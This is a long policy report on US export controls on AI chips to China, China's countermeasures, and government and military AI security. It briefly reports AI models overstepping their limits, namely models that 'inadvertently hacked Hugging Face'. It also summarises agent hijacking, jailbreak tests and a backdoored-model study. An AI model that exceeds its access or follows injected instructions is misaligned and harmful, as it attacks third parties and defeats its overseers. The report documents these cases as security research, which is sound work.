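The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and the licences. It identifies a controlled chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some slower chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area need one too, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

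BIS refuses nearly every licence application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve sales that meet its conditions under case-by-case review. A government can therefore tighten or loosen a control greatly without changing the threshold.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip designed by a Chinese company and made by TSMC in Taiwan can need an American licence. In late 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the same method to more chipmaking equipment. Washington also needs help from the Netherlands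 and Japan, whose companies make machines that American companies do not.

### Four years of revisions

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processing speed, slowed the links between chips, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. At the same time, it extended its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

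Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, half the limit. But TPP doesn't account for memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This makes the H20 much better at running a trained model for customers than at training a new one.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate chip sales worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped sales to most countries, exempted close allies, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Chipmakers and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it eighteen months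 later.

The administration also changed its mind about individual chips. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. In July it promised to grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's. A rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers must certify that the United States has enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also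 requires buyers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

### How long the gaps stayed open

| Gap | Opened or became public | American response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower links (A800, H800) | November 2022 | New threshold, effective November 2023 | 1 year |
| Slower chip with fast memory (H20) | November 2023 | Licence required in April 2025, relaxed in July | 17 months, then reopened |
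| Front companies ordering chips from TSMC | October 2024 | Due-diligence rule, January 2025 | 3 months |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | May 2025 | Guidance, 31 May 2026 | 1 year |
| Renting chips abroad | March 2023 | Rule effective 19 November 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Smuggling | June 2023 | Licences for five more countries, November 2026 | Still open |

One result of the first gap was that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. BIS could have prevented any H800 sales by leaving link speed out of the 2022 rule. But that might not have stopped DeepSeek, because its parent company had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls existed. Together, those chips had more raw processing power than the H800s, though they lacked a feature that made V3 cheaper to train.

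Controls can come too late even when regulators respond quickly. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such components for firms acting for Huawei. Huawei already had its stockpile when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued three months after the discovery, required factories to treat advanced chips as controlled unless approved companies vouched for them.

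Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, but Washington's decision to abandon the diffusion rule made it unclear whether that requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. BIS then clarified that the requirement had never lapsed, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that it is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries bought, and that the guidance lets data centres keep using them.

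Smuggling is the hardest gap to close because it already breaks the law. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were mostly H100s, they provided nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips that an American official expected Huawei to make in 2025. Hiring more inspectors would probably reduce smuggling more than adding another threshold to the rules.

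### The rule on rented chips

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were using cloud services to reach chips they could not import. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and a Chinese engineer who logs in to a server in Malaysia imports no chips. Before November 2026 BIS could do little more than warn cloud companies that if a customer trained a model on their machines and then exported it, they might be helping that customer break the law.

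The November rule gets around this by controlling how a data centre uses the chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that work together as one system share a single limit. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

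The limit equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). At a typical 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could do the estimated training computation for Kimi K2 Thinking in about five and a half months, but would need more than 37 years for Grok 3's. The rule should therefore keep Chinese companies from training the very largest models at one foreign site. They could still run experiments, train smaller models, and serve customers from several separate sites.

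Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts many sales to companies headquartered in the United States.

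In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule could therefore have practical problems that staff at BIS, which has to enforce it, would have caught.

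### Effects on Chinese AI

The controls seem to have restricted China's computing power much more than the quality of its models. In 2025 Epoch AI collected public reports on about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own, so the true gap could be smaller. American companies also spend far more on data centres, which would give them a lead even without controls.

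Chinese factories have not filled the shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI processor, the 910C, in 2026. About 470,000 H200s would match that planned output in total processing performance (TPP), so approving a few large H200 orders could give China as much computing power as a year of 910C production. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations multiplied estimated output by performance per chip and forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His forecast assumes that Chinese factories keep struggling with advanced production.

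Controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of that struggle. Since 2019, the Netherlands has blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. None had been delivered there before the block. Chinese factories instead use older machines, which need more steps and produce more faulty chips. The Netherlands restricted the best of those older machines later, and Chinese customers stocked up before the limits took full effect. China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made working chips.

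The effect on models is harder to measure. Four years of controls have not stopped China from developing models or clearly lengthened their average lag of about seven months. The race in large language models had hardly begun by October 2022, so there is no useful comparison from before the controls. A steady lag could mean that the controls do little, or that China would have caught up without them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) partly credits the controls for the American lead but reports that Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

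The best evidence that rented chips matter comes from Moonshot. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3, according to a report from The Information that KIberblick cites. If Moonshot loses all its computing power abroad, it expects a longer wait between releases, which would delay Kimi K4 by at least six months, to around the middle of 2027. The present American lead is about that long. But the estimate comes from unnamed insiders, and the new rule does not cut off access entirely.

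A fall in chip rental prices also hints that Chinese demand abroad was large, though prices can fall for many reasons. The Business Times reports that an hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says the model's design lets it match models three or four times larger. Such efficiency is one way Chinese companies can keep up with fewer chips.

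### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that Washington's controls have pushed Chinese customers toward Huawei, which Beijing could not do alone. Before the controls, China's internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and their programmers wrote software for them. Customers who lose access to Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips and rewrite their software. Their purchases, fault reports and new software all improve the Chinese product. Once that software exists, they may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the controls. American companies would then have lost the revenue and their influence over the technology China uses.

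Singh's *AGI Race* argues that American measures slowed China but did not stop it, and points to signs that computing power no longer constrains Chinese developers. It cites a count of more than 250 state-backed AI data centres in China. But the number of data centres is weak evidence of how many advanced chips they contain, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the chip ban, not money.

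Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 just when Washington had allowed them again. The controls probably changed the behaviour of private Chinese companies more than they changed Beijing's, because those companies had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei while they could get Nvidia's. Controls do strengthen Huawei's home market, as critics say, but selling China more chips would not make Beijing give up on self-reliance.

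Nvidia's revenue from China was large in the year to January 2025, at about $17 billion, or 13% of its total. But its total revenue had grown from $27 billion to $130 billion in two years, and customers elsewhere were waiting for chips. Nvidia loses little when it cannot sell a chip to China if another customer will buy it at a similar price. It would lose more in a slump, or if Huawei used its protected home market to become a serious exporter.

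### China's controls on minerals and AI

China's strongest response has been to restrict materials that American industry needs. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some Western car plants soon had to stop work. On 9 October it announced much wider controls. Like the American rule on foreign-made chips, these would have covered products made abroad, in this case those containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

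Ten days before China's threat, BIS had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned by half or more, which closed an old way around the blacklist. In November the two governments suspended both the BIS rule and China's measure for a year, and China agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The American suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The governments have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Washington suspended its rule after about six weeks because China could do immediate damage in return. A country considering a new control therefore has a reason to secure its own supplies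 first.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's official text (商务部, 2026) covers large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. One proposal would ban exports of AI that generates and varies malicious code. Chinese companies could still offer models abroad through websites, apps and paid connections to their servers, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But they would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines.

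The draft would restrict a model's core technology if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if its abilities rank among the world's top ten. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies these tests to current models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large enough and closed, so it would be covered. Kimi K3 is also large enough, but its published version would be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public. Unlike a fixed number of operations, the ranking test would adjust as the technology advances, but it would be hard to apply because evaluators disagree and a model can leave the top ten within months.

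The exemption for public technology is sensible, but it does not cover future open releases. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that companies making AI technology open-source could use automatic licensing, with approval almost as soon as they applied. Even a nearly automatic licence would give officials advance notice and a legal way to stop a dangerous release. In July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

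China's draft was partly a late attempt to close a gap in its controls. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The draft includes changes of ownership or control among the exports that companies must already register. Consultation closed on 15 November, and companies must keep registering these exports until a final list takes effect.

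### Congress tries to fix the rules in law

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the rental gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales. The Senate had earlier passed a proposal to make Nvidia serve American buyers first, as part of the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

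The Washington Sun reported that by 3 December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in this year's defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval. BIS has written its own rental rule, so a law would mainly give that rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a president to trade away.

### Earlier, broader or steadier?

The case for earlier action is strongest for gaps that officials already knew about. The Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines came before China had any and still holds back its chip factories. Moonshot, however, built its best model partly on rented chips more than three years after newspapers had described the practice. Officials could have closed that gap by deciding to make the existing limits on chips effective, without having to forecast AI's dangers. Earlier action would not have prevented every mistake, since the October 2022 rule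 came early and still used the wrong measure of a chip.

Broad controls have a weaker record. The diffusion rule, the broadest attempt, angered allies, never took full effect, and left a new gap when the next administration dropped it. But if controls cover only shipments into China, chips can still get there through Malaysia and Singapore. The November rule is a reasonable compromise because it covers customers with Chinese headquarters wherever they rent, and adds licence requirements in five countries where diversion is a known risk. Its success will depend on how quickly BIS handles applications from legitimate buyers in those countries, since slow licensing helped drive satellite customers away from American suppliers.

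Frequent reversals have probably been the worst policy. Each ban gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in Huawei, and each reopening lets them stock up on better chips before the next ban, so Washington gets the drawbacks of a control without its full effect. A stable policy of either selling older chips or refusing to sell them would at least avoid that combination. But a stable policy should not freeze technical details in law, as Congress did with satellites. Congress could settle whether BIS may control rented computing and leave BIS to revise the limit as chips improve, because 12 million TPP will amount to fewer chips, though the same computing power, with each new generation.

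## How is security handled as governments and armed forces adopt AI?

Export controls limit what a rival can buy, but they don't secure the AI a government uses in its own offices and armed forces. A tax office or army adopting AI must choose a supplier, rely on someone to protect the model, and decide how much to test it first. These choices become harder to reverse once staff and other software depend on the system, so the first contract may determine much of an agency's security.

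### Whose model?

In late July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, but it did not make the order public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that agencies should also remove other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. One reason officials gave was that Beijing might obtain sensitive data from DeepSeek's servers in China. The Chinese side called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. The order came eighteen months after DeepSeek became popular, which was faster than the removal of Huawei.

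The US government's most detailed public tests of DeepSeek's security date from September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how testers gave agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

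These weaknesses vary among Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, appeared potentially more robust against both kinds of attack than other Chinese open models, though it still helped testers develop cyberattacks. CAISI's May results for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so the public evidence that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to hijacking concerns models the company has since replaced. A government could instead set a maximum hijacking rate for every supplier, which would also identify careless American suppliers. But an agency could not use such a test to learn what Chinese law might force a supplier to hand over.

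That legal risk depends on how an agency uses the model. With a hosted service, every question and document goes to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change the model at any time. A ban removes this danger almost completely. So does running an open-weight model on the agency's own servers, but eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the user then has to handle access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. Many small agencies would handle these tasks worse than a good commercial host.

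An open model could also contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In 2024, Anthropic showed this was possible by training a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The closest public evidence about a Chinese model came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time, but the rate rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, but an agency that uses the code is less safe in either case.

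Downloaded models are also hard to trace. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported on a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that a company can alter and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing the model in those products can take months. The Homeland Security order covers such products, but agencies cannot remove models their suppliers have not disclosed. Requiring suppliers to list the models in their products would cost little now and make any later ban much easier to carry out.

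Removing Chinese models also doesn't protect an agency from attackers who use them. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees add that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume a safe lead of six months in cyber skills. Five months is close to six and within the four to seven months that UK AISI had already measured, but it gives a hospital very little time to repair its software.

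### Guarding the weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
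| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software through which staff and customers use the model. It thought companies could not yet reach the fifth security level and would need help from governments to do so. Some of that protection has to be built into the chips and the data centre, so a company that leaves it out of a new centre may have to replace hardware later. A company can limit staff access at any time, although researchers used to working freely with the weights may object.

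Anthropic adopted stricter protection in May 2025, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit works because model files are very large. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, is 2.8 terabytes. Copying it would take about six hours at one gigabit a second but 26 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives defenders far more time to notice the theft. Anthropic said then that it had not designed these measures to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind tied its own plans to RAND's security levels in 2025, and warned that one company's security does much less good if its competitors don't match it.

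American law still leaves most AI security decisions to the companies. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the measures. The federal action plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Keeping such measures secret can stop attackers from studying them, but it also prevents smaller developers from copying them and Congress from checking that they exist.

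Outsiders have little evidence of how well AI companies' security works. No American laboratory has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, though a competent thief would leave few traces. A case at Google shows that insiders are a danger. Prosecutors charged the engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

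Evidence of distillation is much stronger. In September 2026 three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Because distillers pose as ordinary customers, developers have to look for fake accounts and unusual patterns of questions.

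Developers also have to contain their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, then tried to add a section on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The incident probably did more than any warning about Chinese spies to interest lawmakers in what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released.

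### Who has to test before use?

An AI agent is harder to secure than a chatbot because it acts on what it reads. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow it as if its user had written it. An agency can limit the damage by giving the agent few permissions, but it has to do so early, because after two years other software may depend on the agent's access and the staff who used to do the work by hand may have left.

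An agency that tests its AI agent only once, or only against existing attacks, can badly underestimate the danger of hijacking. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tried to hijack agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that British and American testers wrote for this model worked 81% of the time. On another set of tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

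Federal civilian agencies have the clearest duty to test. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave them a year to introduce pre-use testing, human oversight and ongoing monitoring for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that largely determines decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies were to stop using systems that did not comply, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase for USAi, the government's shared AI platform. Testing at that stage makes sense because the government can still decide not to buy.

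Companies that run power stations and waterworks mostly get advice on AI security rather than binding rules. In voluntary guidance issued in December 2025, the American and Australian cyber agencies and several partners advised them to consider whether they needed AI at all, to test it away from live equipment, and to keep a person responsible for safety. The agencies were especially doubtful about letting language models make safety decisions. In the European Union, the AI Act will make testing compulsory for AI that helps keep critical infrastructure safe, but lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2027.

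The threat is developing faster than the security rules. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries told company boards that they must be confident their security controls would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and would profit from the spending they recommended. But OpenAI has accepted some limits on its own sales. It initially restricted the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

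Developers face few security duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page about the body that has succeeded CAISI, describes voluntary agreements with American developers and searches for backdoors in rivals' systems. Voluntary testing works while companies want the government's approval, but it gives officials little power over a company that decides it doesn't have time for it.

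### Armed forces in a hurry

A Pentagon strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It created a board that can waive the department's internal requirements, and it treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. CAISI took 22 days from GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, so 30 days may be enough for a laboratory test, but it is too short for a realistic trial with soldiers, jammed radios and an opponent trying to fool the system.

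The same strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government had the legal power to drop the company at once, but Claude was already running on classified networks, so the president gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

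Weapons come under an older and stricter rule. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon needs realistic testing and, in most cases, approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

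China has published less about how its forces approve autonomous weapons. Its military aims for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up everything from supply to targeting. In 2022 it told UN talks that states should ban autonomous weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, so one that could be switched off would remain legal. Beijing has also joined Washington in saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The CNAS report that Huxiu translated finds that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses have kept the military from deploying them widely, which gives the Pentagon a little more time than its strategy assumes.

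There are good reasons to adopt AI quickly. Soldiers find faults that testers miss, and if a developer replaces its model every few months, the results of a two-year trial will be out of date when it ends. For software that drafts letters or sorts maintenance records, early use with a few units is probably the best test available, and mistakes are easy to undo.

Weapons are different because a fault can kill people and also end the weapon's usefulness. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Another Patriot unit killed an American pilot less than two weeks later. In the middle of the war, the army had to restrict how its crews used the system. More realistic testing might have delayed some of the Patriot's software, but commanders could then have relied on it when they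 needed it.

Whether testing slows adoption depends partly on how good a government is at testing. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that capable bureaucracies are a neglected source of national advantage. He predicts that governments that rebuild their procedures and staff around AI will make better decisions faster, including in defence, and that other countries will adopt their systems and standards. He considers China's digital government highly effective and a successful export, and says the United States leads in models but lacks a clear vision for using them in its own bureaucracy. His essay is a forecast based on comparing four powers, so it does not measure the size of the advantage.

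He does not discuss weapons testing, but his argument applies to it. An office with enough skilled testers, its own test ranges and access to combat data can approve a good system quickly, while an understaffed one causes delays whether or not it finds faults. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent operational testing office by about half, saying it duplicated other work. If it did, the armed forces lost little, but if not, they will wait longer for tests or go without them, and the demand for speed makes going without them more likely.

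### The request to pause code-breaking research

In December 2026 a security agency reportedly tried to slow American AI research. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name any algorithm, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

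Their statement does not mention any request to pause. That claim comes from The New York Times, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. It reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. On 8 December the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had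 asked for a pause in one narrow field.

Official accounts of the danger also differ. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be accurate if an attack is possible but still needs enormous computing power. VandeHei reports that the laboratories have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

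Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research, but not to caution in publishing it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports close coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, so that defenders have time to respond. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. An American pause would therefore leave the flaws for someone else to find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is a standard one among cryptographers. The laboratories cited it with approval in their statement, which suggests that they had little enthusiasm for a pause.

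The best argument for a pause is that a finished attack could be stolen. VandeHei describes a fear among intelligence officials that China could take the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. If the companies' security falls short of RAND's upper levels, each further advance may also help a foreign spy. A short pause to move the work to a better-protected team would reduce that risk, and would do little harm if rivals are several months behind. A long pause would make sense only if the NSA knew that nobody else was close, which it could hardly know.

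VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June is stricter in practice than its written terms suggest. Companies may accept secret oversight more readily than a law, but they cannot easily appeal it, and voters cannot tell whether it protects them.

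The defence against the new attacks exists because officials prepared early for quantum computers. In 2016 NIST, the federal standards agency, began looking for encryption that could withstand them, and it published the first three standards in 2024. These standards rely on different mathematics from the older encryption, and the laboratories say the new weaknesses do not affect them. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing the old ones.

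Replacing current encryption methods means retrofitting almost everything connected to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. That may be just in time if Chinese developers are four to nine months behind. Most banks, hospitals and government offices will take longer, and spies can record their encrypted traffic today and keep it until someone works out how to read it.

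## Can rival powers agree on AI rules while they compete?

A government can replace its own encryption alone, but it needs an agreement to keep a rival from losing control of a model or mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements while each was trying to get ahead of the other. Their first attempt failed. It came within a year of the first atomic bomb and was more ambitious than any later one.

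### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. The idea came from a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had drafted for the State Department that spring. They doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. If nations were not allowed to own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

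Baruch added that the UN should punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, about nine at the time, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, work out controls separately, and keep the veto.

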